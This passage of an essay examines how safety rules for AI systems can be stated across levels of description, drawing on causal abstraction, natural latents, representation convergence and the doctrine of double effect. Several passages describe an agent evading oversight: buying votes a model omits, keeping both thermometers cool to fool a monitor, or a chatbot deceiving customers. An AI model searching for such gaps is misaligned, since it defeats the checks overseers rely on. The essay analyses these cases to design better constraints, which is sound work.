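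The strictest definition is *constructive abstraction*, a strong abstraction in which each higher-level variable depends only on its own separate group of lower-level variables. The higher level may ignore some lower-level variables. The energy model fails this test too, because mass contributes to both energies. Beckers and Halpern expected constructive abstraction to be the most useful kind in practice. It makes sense only when the variables in a group work alike. For example, if several causes each add to several effects, and every cause has the same total influence, one can replace the causes and the effects with their averages.

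None of these definitions determines which mapping to use. Rubenstein and colleagues acknowledged that they had no criterion for choosing among the exact transformations of a model. People can therefore still dispute a choice of mapping, such as the mayor's choice between counting groups and counting voters, even when both mappings are faithful.

### One bought vote

The definition of an abstraction shows exactly why fixing one vote has no counterpart in the higher-level model of the 99-voter election. G₁, G₂ and G₃ are the totals for the three groups of 33 voters.

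Suppose someone fixes all 33 votes in the first group, with 20 for the proposition. G₁ is then 20 in every state that fits this description, and everything outside the group can vary. The intervention therefore translates to "set G₁ to 20".

Now suppose someone fixes only voter 3's vote, at "for". The other 32 members of her group can still vote either way, so the states that fit have

1 ≤ G₁ ≤ 33

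and only a total of 0 is impossible. An intervention on G₁ would leave it one possible value, and no intervention would leave it all 34. This leaves 33, so it is neither, and the act has no translation. Fixing 32 votes doesn't help, because G₁ still has two possible values. A rule against setting a group's total therefore applies to someone who buys all 33 votes in a group, but not to someone who buys 32.

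Suppose 49 of the other 98 voters are for the proposition and 49 are against, and voter 3 plans to vote against, so the proposition is about to lose by 50 votes to 49. Someone pays her to switch her vote, and it wins by 50 to 49. The payment is an exact example of an uncovered act, because it changes the winner, which is a higher-level variable, but no higher-level intervention corresponds to it.

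The bribe can't be translated by its effect, because that effect depends on how the first group was going to vote, and the translation of an intervention can't depend on background conditions. If the group was going to cast 16 votes for the proposition, buying voter 3's vote has the same effect as setting G₁ to 17. If the group was going to cast 20, it has the same effect as setting G₁ to 21, and if voter 3 was going to vote for the proposition anyway, it has no effect.

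The mapping of states has no such gap, since every set of ballots gives some total for each group and some winner. We can therefore always tell whether a rule about outcomes, such as "the proposition must not pass", has been followed. But many of the rules people want concern how an outcome comes about. The campaign may change the result with advertisements but not with bribes, and somebody who knows only the totals and the winner may not be able to tell which it used. The rule against manipulation has the same problem. A customer may buy the same coat because a chatbot described it well or because the chatbot frightened her, and the sale looks the same in the shop's accounts.

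Adding a variable for the number of bought votes would close this gap, although added variables can also change verdicts that seemed settled.

### Interventions that the agent chooses

Every definition so far refers to a set of *allowed interventions*. In this literature, "allowed" means that the comparison between the models includes the intervention, whether or not a rule permits it. Beckers and Halpern describe the set as the interventions we care about, perhaps because they involve variables we control.

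The election model's predictions are therefore guaranteed to be correct only if nobody does anything except run advertisements. A political scientist can accept this condition because she chooses which questions to study. But when an AI system runs the campaign, the condition fails if the system can also send money to voters, even if the modeller is only interested in advertisements. A system that searches for ways to win also has a reason to look for actions the model leaves out.

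The stricter definitions, strong and constructive abstraction, don't solve this problem, even though they don't let the modeller choose the list of interventions. They cover every lower-level intervention that has a translation, and buying voter 3's vote has none. Beckers and Halpern remark that one can easily extend the election example into a constructive abstraction by adding interventions, but the guarantee would still not cover buying her vote.

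One remaining option is to limit the agent until everything it can do is on the list, for instance by giving the campaign program only two buttons and no access to a bank account. This resembles Arbital's advice to permit a limited set of well-understood actions. The other is to make the higher level detailed enough that every available act has a translation, but the resulting model may be as complicated as the one it was meant to replace.

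Even if the agent is limited to sending text, as the shopping chatbot is, every possible message needs a translation. "Deceives the customer" can't be the translation of any message on its own, because "The discount ends at midnight" is a lie on one day and a helpful reminder on another, and ω doesn't take the day into account. The model would need a variable for when the discount really ends and another for what the chatbot's operator has told it. Deception would then be a relation between several variables, so a rule against it would have to refer to states as well as acts. Such a rule is possible, but it requires more than a list of forbidden interventions.

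### Abstractions that are nearly faithful

Few real models satisfy the consistency condition exactly. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, therefore extended the theory to higher-level models that are only roughly right. For a single intervention, one can measure the error as the distance D between the ends of the two routes:

E(i) = D(H(ω(i)), τ(L(i)))

An abstraction usually has many interventions, so measuring its overall error requires choosing how to combine their individual errors. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (Schooltink and Zennaro, 2026) uses the largest error. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) uses the average, which is easier to estimate from a sample.

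The choice between average and largest error matters a great deal for a constraint. Suppose an agent has a million possible acts, and the higher-level model is exactly right about all but one, where the error is 1. The average error is 0.000001 and the largest error is 1. An agent that acted at random would almost never choose the act the model gets wrong, but an agent that searches for a way around the rule might quickly find it.

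Méloux and colleagues tested how well such measures detect a bad abstraction. They took ten simulated systems with accepted higher-level explanations, including a gas of particles, a population of predators and prey, and the transistors of the MOS 6502, a 1970s microprocessor. They then broke the explanations in known ways and tested more than thirty measures. Only measures based on interventions reliably separated the sound explanations from the broken ones.

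Even those needed an extra step. An abstraction usually ignores some lower-level variables on the grounds that they make no difference, so the researchers scrambled the ignored variables to see whether the higher-level result changed. In six experiments with planted faults, their measure caught all six with this step and missed two without it. This may be the study's most useful finding for constraints, since an agent can act on ignored variables without doing anything that the higher-level model describes.

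Thirty sampled interventions exposed most of the broken explanations, but rare faults took more. In one experiment, a small neural network ranked the items in a list, and the false explanation went wrong only when the first item was the smallest. That happens once in 15 tries for a list of 15 items, and the number of tests needed rose in proportion to the length of the list. In general, if a fault affects a small fraction p of cases, it takes about 3/p random tests to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, so a fault in one case in a million would take about three million tests. Méloux and colleagues also warn that a sufficiently contrived mapping could pass their test, a problem that grows when there is no limit on how complicated mappings can be.

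Errors can also depend on background conditions. Most earlier measures hold these conditions fixed, whereas *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) combines errors across different conditions as well as interventions. For example, a mapping from brain activity to beliefs that works for rested customers might fail for exhausted ones, and the average error over rested customers would not reveal the failure.

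Approximation need not be fatal, because a known error can become a safety margin. *Using causal abstractions to accelerate decision-making in complex bandit problems* (2025) uses a bound on how much the expected reward of an action can change when one moves to the higher level:

|μ(a) − μ(ω(a))| ≤ s + e

Here μ(a) is the expected reward of the lower-level action a, and μ(ω(a)) is the expected reward of its higher-level counterpart. The terms s and e measure how far the two models disagree about effects and rewards, respectively. The same reasoning would work with harm in place of reward. If the limit on expected harm is 0.10 and the two errors add up to 0.03, a supervisor who approves only actions with a predicted harm of 0.07 or less will stay within the limit. This is an advantage over a list of forbidden words, whose possible error is unknown. But the supervisor has to know the errors,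 and the bound covers only actions that have a higher-level counterpart.

### Abstracting an agent's own actions

Causal models of this kind treat an act as a single setting of variables, but agents usually act in sequences. *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2024) handles sequences by describing an agent at two levels in a formal logic of actions. Each higher-level action corresponds to a small lower-level program, and each higher-level fact to a lower-level condition.

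In their example, an agent takes a parcel from a warehouse to a café. At the higher level, the agent chooses routes and then delivers the parcel. At the lower level, a route consists of two roads with a stop between them, and "deliver" means unloading the parcel and then getting a signature. The parcel counts as delivered when it is both unloaded and signed for.

The higher-level theory is a *sound abstraction* if every situation that the lower-level theory allows has a matching higher-level situation. Two situations match if the same higher-level facts hold in both, a higher-level action is possible exactly when the lower-level program that implements it can run, and the resulting situations match in the same way. Every way of carrying out a given series of higher-level actions therefore has the same higher-level effects.

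Another consequence is close to what a safety constraint requires. If carrying out some higher-level actions could bring about a condition at the lower level, this must also be possible according to the higher-level theory. So if the higher-level theory implies that no series of its actions ends with a lost parcel, no way of carrying out those actions ends with one either.

In the example, the rule that priority parcels may not travel by route B survives in this way. At the lower level, "priority" means that the parcel is express or the weather is bad, and in either case the agent can't take the road to route B's halfway stop. The higher-level theory doesn't settle whether this parcel has priority, so it leaves route B open. The lower-level theory includes the fact that the parcel is express, so it excludes the route. A sound abstraction can leave open a danger in this way, but it never excludes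 one that the details allow, which would be the worse error in a safety check.

The guarantee has two limits that matter for constraints. First, it applies only at the end of each higher-level action. Suppose the rule is that the parcel must never be at L1, the halfway stop on route A. At the higher level, the agent takes route A and the parcel goes from the warehouse to the end of the route, so it is never at L1. At the lower level, the agent drives it through L1, which breaks the rule. The abstraction is still sound, because the breach begins and ends within a single higher-level action.

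The other limit concerns steps that belong to no higher-level action. Suppose the agent can also open the parcel on the way, and none of the programs for the higher-level actions includes this step. The abstraction is still sound, because soundness concerns only sequences that carry out higher-level actions. Banihashemi and colleagues exclude such cases with a separate assumption that every lower-level sequence the agent can execute is part of carrying out some series of higher-level actions. They introduce it so that an observer can always describe what the agent is doing in higher-level terms. They also mention a weaker version that applies only to the behaviour allowed by a given program. Both versions are assumptions about the agent, so someone has to ensure that the agent satisfies them.

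### Guaranteed safe AI

The safety programme that Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* depends heavily on models of this kind. It would give AI systems quantitative safety guarantees using three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme along these lines that Dalrymple designed.

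The proposal covers world models of very different quality, from learned simulators that nobody can inspect to models that experts have audited. Models near the top of the scale come with a proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics. A rule stated in the higher-level terms of such a model would also hold at the lower levels, down to physics. If the model is weaker, a proof that the agent follows the rule could contain no errors and still omit the act that matters. For example, a verifier using the group-level election model could prove that no choice of advertisements breaks the rules, while the campaign went on buying votes.

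Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that a proof is about symbols, not the physical world, and that nobody can model people or living things in enough detail to support strong guarantees about the threats that worry people most. Supporters can answer that a world model can be cautious without being complete, by allowing for a range of possibilities as a sound abstraction does, and that the first uses can be in limited settings such as running an electricity grid. This is a good answer for the grid, where engineers built the parts and can restrict what the AI system controls, but it is much weaker for a chatbot that talks to millions of people.

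By 2026 AI systems could write long machine-checked proofs, so producing the proof is less of an obstacle than it was two years earlier. The world model is harder to produce. Xia and Bareinboim (2024), in *Neural Causal Abstractions*, point out that the usual definitions are for checking whether one given model is an abstraction of another, but in practice nobody has the true lower-level model. They propose learning the higher-level model from limited data and some knowledge of the causal structure. Schooltink and Zennaro start from several detailed models that each describe part of a system, such as one of hunting and deer and another of wolves and squirrels, and fit them into one coarser model. This is closer to how scientific knowledge comes, but a rule can then be checked at the lower level only where one of the detailed models applies.

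AI may also help to write the abstractions. In *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains*, Banihashemi, Patel and Lespérance (2025) asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model now well behind the best, to simplify descriptions of planning problems. It made almost no errors when it only had to drop a detail, such as the view from a hotel room, but made more when merging alternative actions or sequences of actions. Planning software and human experts checked the results, but nobody proved that the abstractions were sound. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes, and they might also produce the proof for a delivery company, which can write down what its vans are able to do. However, nobody yet knows how to write the lower-level model for "never manipulate a human", and a proof about any model may not hold for the real machine.

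## The view that good concepts are shared between levels

An overseer with a complete model of a customer's neurons would still have to find her beliefs and fears in it. Some researchers expect this to be easier than pessimists suppose, because they think the world makes certain higher-level variables hard to do without. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth calls this idea the natural abstraction hypothesis. By abstracting, he means summarizing the information in one part of the world that is relevant to distant parts. A room holds an enormous number of air molecules, but someone deciding whether to bring a coat needs only the temperature. *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* proposes that most human concepts are short summaries of this kind, and that many different sorts of mind will arrive at roughly the same ones. If so, anyone could translate a rule written in those concepts into the terms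 of any competent agent's model.

The difficulty for this view is that two agents can predict the same things with very different models. In an example from *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Alice explains a series of numbers as rolls of a biased die, while Bob predicts them equally well with a large neural network. Bob's network may have nothing labelled "bias". In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when Alice can be certain that Bob's model contains her concept anyway. In the case of a safety constraint, Alice is the person who writes the rule and Bob is the AI system that has to follow it.

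### Mediation and redundancy

A latent variable, or latent, is a variable that an agent never observes directly but uses to explain what it does observe. Take a sealed box of gas that has settled to an even temperature. Let X₁ and X₂ be the exact molecular states of two well-separated chunks of the gas, and let Λ be the temperature.

The first condition is *mediation*. Once you know the temperature, the state of one chunk gives you no further information about the other:

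P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

The second is *redundancy*. You can work out the temperature from either chunk alone:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. In practice the conditions hold only approximately, and only for suitable chunks. If the chunks touch, molecules near the boundary affect each other in ways that the temperature doesn't account for. If a chunk is a single molecule, its speed is very weak evidence of the temperature.

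Many variables meet only one of the two conditions. "Whether the gas is above 20 degrees" is redundant, since it can be determined from either chunk, but it isn't a mediator, because two chunks above 20 degrees still share an exact temperature. The temperature together with the position of one molecule in the left chunk is a mediator, but it isn't redundant, because the position can't be determined from the right chunk. A natural latent meets both conditions, so it contains everything the chunks share and nothing else.

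### What the theorems guarantee

Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem is that a mediator determines any redundant variable. If Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and another variable Λ′ can be read from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone, then Λ′ is a function of Λ. Roughly, whatever X₁ and X₂ have in common has to pass through Λ, so Λ must contain it.

If Bob's latent is a mediator, each of its states must determine the temperature. Suppose that in one state the gas were at 20 degrees half the time and at 30 degrees the other half. Since the chunks vary independently once the latent is fixed, two chunks would be at different temperatures half the time, which is impossible because the chunks always have the same temperature.

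If Alice's latent is natural, it is guaranteed to be a function of whatever latent Bob uses, provided that his is a mediator and that they agree on the probability of each combination of X₁ and X₂. Bob's latent doesn't have to be natural, and he can disagree with her about everything else. Even if he described the gas as quantum fields, her temperature would still be a function of his description. The programmers of the diamond maximizer lacked this kind of link. It also bears on disputed mappings, because if two people both use natural latents over the same chunks, each latent determines the other, and the two people can differ only in what they call things.

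The conditions are also necessary, as long as Alice's own latent is a mediator. Bob could use a clumsy latent, such as the complete state of the left chunk, X₁, which is a mediator because it leaves nothing about the left chunk unexplained. He could equally use X₂. For Alice's guarantee to cover every mediator Bob might choose, her latent must be a function of X₁ alone and also a function of X₂ alone, which is what redundancy means. So if the concept in a rule isn't a natural latent, some possible agent makes equally good predictions with a model from which nobody can recover the concept. This doesn't imply that anyone will build such an agent.

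### Two batches of coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell work out the size of the error in one case. Carol has a coin of unknown bias, and she considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which is the side that came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips.

The bias is a perfect mediator, since someone who already knows it can't predict the second batch any better by seeing the first. The median of the first batch is nearly redundant, because the first batch gives it exactly and the second batch usually has the same median. Wentworth and Lorell measure how far it is from fully redundant using entropy, the average uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. Someone who sees only the second batch has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first.

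A rough check gives the same answer. A batch of 1,000 flips determines a coin's bias to within about 1/√1000, or 0.03. The median is therefore uncertain only for coins with a bias within about 0.03 of one half, which are 6 per cent of all coins. The uncertainty for those coins is roughly one bit, so the average over all coins is about 0.06 bits.

With two batches, the theorem gives

H(median | bias) ≤ ε(mediation) + 2 × ε(redundancy) = 0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits

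The 2 allows for an error in each batch. Since the first batch gives its own median exactly, the bound falls to 0.058, and a direct calculation gives a true value of about 0.04. Anyone who models the coin by its bias can therefore nearly always translate a statement about the median.

These figures are averages over the coins Carol expects to encounter. For a coin with a bias of exactly one half, the uncertainty is a full bit and the translation is useless. An agent that can choose the coin can pick one with that bias.

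### What the guarantee takes for granted

Alice and Bob must make exactly the same predictions about the two chunks, not just similar ones. Wentworth and Lorell themselves show why with a counterexample in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*. A channel carries a message of a million random bits. Alice is almost certain that the channel works and the output matches the input. Bob is almost certain that it is broken and the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a chance of about one in 2⁵⁰. Alice's natural latent is the whole message, while Bob's is empty because he thinks the input and output have nothing in common. Yet their predictions are only about 50 bits apart by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the measure of error that the theorems rely on.

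A commenter replies that these two agents have different concepts because, as far as they can tell, they live in very different worlds, and that people and AI systems that learned from similar data are unlikely to differ in this way. That seems right, but 50 bits of evidence would be enough to turn Alice's view into Bob's, and six typed characters contain about that much data. So a short message could greatly change an agent's concepts, even if they started out identical to ours. Wentworth and Lorell found a partial fix, a different way of constructing the latents that leaves the agents only about 100 bits apart on what each value of a latent implies about the channel.

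Alice and Bob also need to agree on how to divide the world into pieces. Nobody can tell from a single carbon atom whether it belongs to a dog or a cat, so "dog" is not redundant over atoms. It may be redundant over larger pieces, such as a paw and an ear. An agent that divided the animal up differently would not be guaranteed to find our concept.

Finally, there may be no natural latent. An exact one exists only if some quantity has the same value in both chunks and accounts for every connection between them. Many everyday connections don't meet this condition. For example, the heights of a brother and sister are related, but no quantity both explains the relationship and can be determined with certainty from either height alone.

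### Manipulation and successors

No one has shown that "manipulation" or "successor" is a natural latent over any division of the world, and there are reasons to doubt it. Nobody can detect the chatbot's lie about the discount from the message alone or from the shop's calendar alone, so the lie isn't redundant over the two. One could combine the message and the calendar into one chunk, but then a second chunk would also have to reveal the lie. The customer's later complaint might reveal it, though successful manipulation often produces no complaint.

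"Successor" has a similar weakness. Whether one model is another's successor depends on who helped to build it. Examining the weights alone cannot settle this, because two models with identical weights can have different histories.

A chatbot's general tendency to deceive is more likely to be shared between levels than a single deceptive act is. The tendency is more like the bias of a coin. If ten thousand of the chatbot's conversations were split in half, either half should give about the same estimate of it. A rule about what a system tends to do may therefore translate more reliably than a rule about a single act.

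### Do separately trained networks agree?

The theorems do not establish which concepts AI systems learn. Most of the evidence on that question comes from comparing neural networks with one another. A network turns each input into a list of numbers, called a representation, and similar inputs usually get similar lists. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

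*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes the original test. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia and gave the images to a vision model and the captions to a language model. For each captioned image, they found the ten most similar images according to the vision model and the ten most similar captions according to the language model. The score was the share of items that appeared on both lists. Stronger language models got higher scores.

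When Koepke and colleagues repeated the test with one pair of models, the score was 0.135, compared with about 0.01 for chance. The score fell to 0.008, or about one shared neighbour for every twelve queries, when they enlarged the collection to 15 million items. Scores held steady for pairs of models that both used images or both used text. In a large collection, the vision model might match a photograph of a car with other cars in the same pose, while the language model matches its caption with other captions about the same make. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organize the detail within them differently. They compare this to the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea that a tick lives in a world of warmth and a bat in a world of echoes.

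Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, attribute at least part of this fall to the test. The ten nearest items out of 15 million are much closer than the ten nearest out of 1,024, so the larger collection tests finer distinctions. Both groups found that the score stays roughly stable if the number of neighbours grows in step with the collection. The two accounts are compatible, and fine distinctions matter most for a rule. A chatbot that broadly agrees with us about which messages are sales talk may still disagree about where persuasion becomes manipulation.

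The size of the networks can also inflate similarity scores. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out that wide networks can score as similar even when their inputs are unrelated, and that deep networks have more layers in which a good match can occur by chance. To correct for this, they shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the images, and counted only similarity above the level that shuffled pairs typically reach. One of their measures, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities among all the inputs at once. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correction reduced the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA score from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between ability and neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are increasingly similar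 in which inputs they represent as neighbours, but not in how far apart they place them.

Shi and colleagues question this too. Within one family of language models, the correlation between size and CKA score was 0.68 before the correction and −0.85 after it. They could predict the drop from features of the individual models, without comparing any two. The trend had the same direction when they applied the correction at a fixed layer instead of the best-matching one. They consider it an open question whether models converge on the overall arrangement of inputs.

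It is also unclear whether the similarity comes from learning. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models with random weights had a CKA score of 0.864, while trained ones scored only 0.612, which suggests that much of the similarity comes from a shared design. CKA may be a poor measure here because of how it behaves with wide networks. *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) instead rotates the representations of many models into one shared space and then matches individual inputs. With 300 inputs to choose from, the matches were correct far more often than the 1 in 300 expected from guessing. How well trained networks agreed on a given input was largely unrelated to how well untrained networks agreed on it, so training does seem to add something the networks share.

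Results from 2025 were also mixed. Koepke and colleagues cite Schnaus and colleagues, who matched images to text without paired examples, but only on small standard datasets. They also cite Hadgi and colleagues, who found weaker agreement for models of three-dimensional shapes. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but adds that there is no consensus on what the networks are converging to.

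Networks that learn from human photographs and writing might share concepts because the world contains natural latents, or because they all learned from data that people produced. Either would help someone who wants an AI system to understand a rule today. But if the cause is the shared human data, a system that goes on to learn mostly from its own experiments could stop sharing those concepts.

### When an agent looks for exceptions

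All these scores are averages over ordinary inputs. Two representations can agree on one range of inputs and differ elsewhere, as *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out, so any claim of convergence is relative to the inputs tested. Good performance doesn't establish convergence either. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) reports groups of networks that do equally well at a task but differ in how closely their representations agree.

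*Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) reports the most encouraging result. It fitted a linear translation between the representations of two language models, using only general text such as Wikipedia articles and film reviews. Most of the accuracy carried over when the translation was used for classification tasks unrelated to that text, and adding up to 128 examples from the task closed most of the remaining gap. So the agreement between models can extend well beyond the data used to measure it. But the new tasks were also ordinary, and nobody searched for the sentences that the translation gets most wrong.

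An agent can also destroy the conditions that made a concept natural. Suppose the rule is that the gas in a box must never go above 60 degrees, and the agent lights a flame under one corner. Soon that corner is at 200 degrees while the far end is still at 20, so the gas no longer has a single temperature, and whether the agent has broken the rule depends on which part of the gas one measures. A natural latent depends on what Alice and Bob expect to observe when they make their models, and the agent's action changes what there is to observe. A commenter on *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* suggests also using predictions about interventions to judge how close two models are, which would bring the theory closer to the work on faithful abstraction.

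This failure is at least easy to notice. An overseer could put a thermometer at each end of the box and stop the agent as soon as the readings differ, much as Armstrong would have an agent stop when two readings of a concept conflict. The check works only if the agent can't control both readings, since an agent that kept both ends cool while it heated the middle would pass.

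## The view that rules should govern an agent's aims

On this view, a rule should apply to an agent's intentions, or more broadly to its character, and not to events in the world. Acts that a rule fails to cover and rare errors in a mapping between levels of description do most damage when an agent is searching for them, and an agent that doesn't want the forbidden result has no reason to search. An agent that cools both ends of a box of gas to fool the thermometers does so because it wants the gas hot. A chatbot that would rather lose a sale than frighten a customer won't look for a way to frighten her that the word "manipulate" doesn't cover.

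Anthropic's constitution for Claude leans this way. Askell and colleagues want Claude to find the best action in situations that rules might fail to anticipate. They compare it to an experienced senior professional, whom people trust to use judgement instead of a rigid checklist. They also explain their reasons for the hard constraints so that Claude can understand and ideally agree with them. Their central aspiration is for Claude to be "a genuinely good, wise, and virtuous agent". The blogger Zvi, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, quotes this passage and imagines a rock inscribed "do the right thing". Anyone who understood that instruction well enough would need no other rules, nor the instruction itself.

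The constitution still has fixed rules, largely because Anthropic worries that its efforts to give Claude good values will fail. When it announced the document, Anthropic said such rules can make a model's actions more predictable, transparent and testable, but work badly when a model follows them too rigidly or meets a situation nobody foresaw. Askell and colleagues deliberately use words like "virtue" and "wisdom" because they expect a model trained on so much human writing to reason in human concepts. This approach therefore also depends on everyday concepts, but moves them from a list of forbidden acts into the agent's motives.

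### Intention under a description

Suppose a tram's brakes fail, and the driver steers onto a side track to avoid five people, knowing that she will kill a man standing there. With one movement of her hand, she turns the tram, saves five people, kills a man and wears down the points. The philosophers Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson held that this is one act under several descriptions, and that an act can be intentional under one description and not under another. Anscombe's test, as Frey (2023) explains it, is whether the agent can answer "Why?" with a reason for acting. The result also depends on what the agent knows. The driver can say why she turned the tram, but if asked why she wore down the points, she may say only that she didn't know she was doing that.

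Replacing one name with another can also change whether a description fits what an agent intended. In an example from *Plans and their Accomplishment* (Pruss, 2006), Marcus kills Cicero to help Tully, whom he believes to be a rival writer. He doesn't realize that Cicero and Tully are the same man. Marcus intended Cicero's death, but his plan makes no sense if we say he intended Tully's.

A rule against intending a result therefore has the same weakness as a rule against causing it, because someone has to decide which description of the act counts. Moral philosophers have argued about this problem for decades, mostly in discussions of killing.

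### The man in the cave

The doctrine of double effect, usually credited to Thomas Aquinas, holds that a harm that would be wrong to cause as a means or an end is sometimes permissible as a side effect, but only if the good at stake is large enough to justify it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, the standard example contrasts two bomber pilots. One attacks a military target and foresees that civilians nearby will die, while the other kills civilians to break the enemy's will. Even if both kill the same number, the doctrine can permit the first pilot's attack and condemn the second's.

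Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, tests the doctrine on a party of cave explorers. A fat man leading them out gets stuck in the mouth of the cave while floodwater rises behind him. The others have a stick of dynamite. In one version his head is outside, so if they do nothing, he will survive and they will drown. They might blow him up and then say that they intended only to remove an obstruction and merely foresaw his death.

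Foot calls this ridiculous, and expects supporters of the doctrine to reject it too. But they don't need his death to escape, since their plan would work just as well if he somehow survived the blast. Foot suggests that the blast and the death are too close together for anyone to aim at one and not the other, then asks what the criterion of closeness could be, a question known as the closeness problem. Without a criterion, almost any agent can describe its aim narrowly enough to leave out the harm, and the doctrine becomes what McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, calls "limitlessly permissive".

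### Attempts to say what counts as too close

Jonathan Bennett made the problem harder with a bomber who claims that he needs civilians only to *seem* dead until the war ends. The obvious objection is that he makes them seem dead by killing them, so their deaths are his means. FitzPatrick (2006), in *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"*, points out that the bomber has a better reply, which is that his means is to hit people hard enough to put them in a condition that looks like death, and that their deaths are a further effect.

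Bennett considered several criteria and found a problem with each. Under one, a harm is intended whenever causing it is the same act as something the agent intended. But the tram driver's turning the tram is the same act as her killing the man, so she would count as intending his death. Under another, a harm is too close if the means makes it inevitable, but the man on the side track may be certain to die as well. A third, that the means must logically entail the harm, leaves out Foot's other example, in which a surgeon crushes the skull of a fetus to save the mother. The fetus's death doesn't follow from the crushing by logic alone. Bennett offered a minimal answer to the bomber, but he didn't think it could support much of the traditional doctrine.

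FitzPatrick's own criterion is that a harm is too close if the intended result *constitutes* it and doesn't merely cause it. Turning the tram causes a death further down the line, whereas the man's being blown to pieces constitutes his death. An agent who knows this can't aim at blowing him to pieces without aiming at his death, just as nobody can aim at a spot on a target without aiming at the target.

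This criterion handles the cave case well, but FitzPatrick restricts it to natural relations. Under some universities' rules, getting an F constitutes losing financial aid, and a teacher can surely intend the grade without intending the loss. The criterion is also harder to apply when the harm is more remote from the means. If a woman cuts an attacker to distract him and he bleeds to death a day later, the cut looks more like a cause of his death than something that constitutes it. FitzPatrick accepts that some cases will remain unclear.

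Saying that one state constitutes another relies on a mapping between levels of description. Everyone knows that mapping in the case of a man and a stick of dynamite, but not in the case of neural activity and a customer's fear. FitzPatrick's criterion is therefore least helpful in the cases where a rule about an AI system would most need it.

In *Actions, intentions, and consequences* (1989), Warren Quinn tries to avoid closeness altogether. He objects to any choice in which an agent harms people by deliberately involving them in something for the agent's own purposes, even if the agent does not intend the harm. As Pruss (2020) restates it, the intended effect on the victim must be a harm, and the agent must foresee that it will result in death. Blowing a man up meets both conditions, so the explorers' excuse fails.

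The proposal treats cases differently when they seem equally bad. Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, imagine a bomb in a library, next to some valuable books. In one case, we send Mary to carry the bomb away without telling her what it is, and it kills her. In another, we carry the bomb to the table where Mary is working and leave it there, and it kills her. Mary's involvement serves our purpose only in the first case, so on Quinn's account killing her is harder to justify in that case. Quinn's principle is also weaker than a constraint, because it only demands a larger benefit in return for the harm and doesn't forbid anything outright.

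Pruss's 2006 paper looks at what an agent accomplishes instead of what it intends. In his example, a rich eccentric promises to save a million lives if you enter his zoo at night and shoot the first mammal you see. That mammal is the zookeeper, and you know this but shoot anyway. Pruss argues that you may not have intended to kill a human, since his being human played no part in your reasons. But the mammal's death is the human's death, so carrying out your plan accomplished the death of a human, however you described it to yourself.

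This closes the loophole for two descriptions of one event, but not for a cause and its effect. If someone throws a bystander in front of a runaway tram to stop it, the plan requires only that his body absorb the impact. His death is a separate event, caused by the impact. Pruss adds another rule, that it is typically wrong to accomplish a grave danger to an innocent person who hasn't consented, but leaves open how to count accomplishments. In the cave case, one would still have to decide whether the man's being blown up and his dying are one event or two.

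The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that no clear resolution has emerged. It also describes a problem with judging intentions by common sense. In experiments by Joshua Knobe, people were more likely to say that someone had caused a result intentionally when they disapproved of it. An overseer who used such judgements to decide whether an AI system had broken a rule might therefore be relying on a prior view that its act was wrong.

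### Intention in a causal model

Computer scientists have tried to replace such judgements with a calculation. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the idea that an agent intends an effect if it would not have acted without that effect. They count an agent as intending to affect a set of variables if fixing them at the values its act would give them makes some alternative act at least as good for the agent, and fixing only some of them would not.

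The definition can be applied to the version of Foot's cave in which the man would survive if the party waited. Let A be 1 if the party lights the dynamite and 0 if it waits. Let S be 1 if the party escapes, and D be 1 if the man dies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the party values its escape at 10 and his death at −2:

value = 10S − 2D

Blasting is worth 10 − 2 = 8 and waiting is worth 0, so they light the dynamite.

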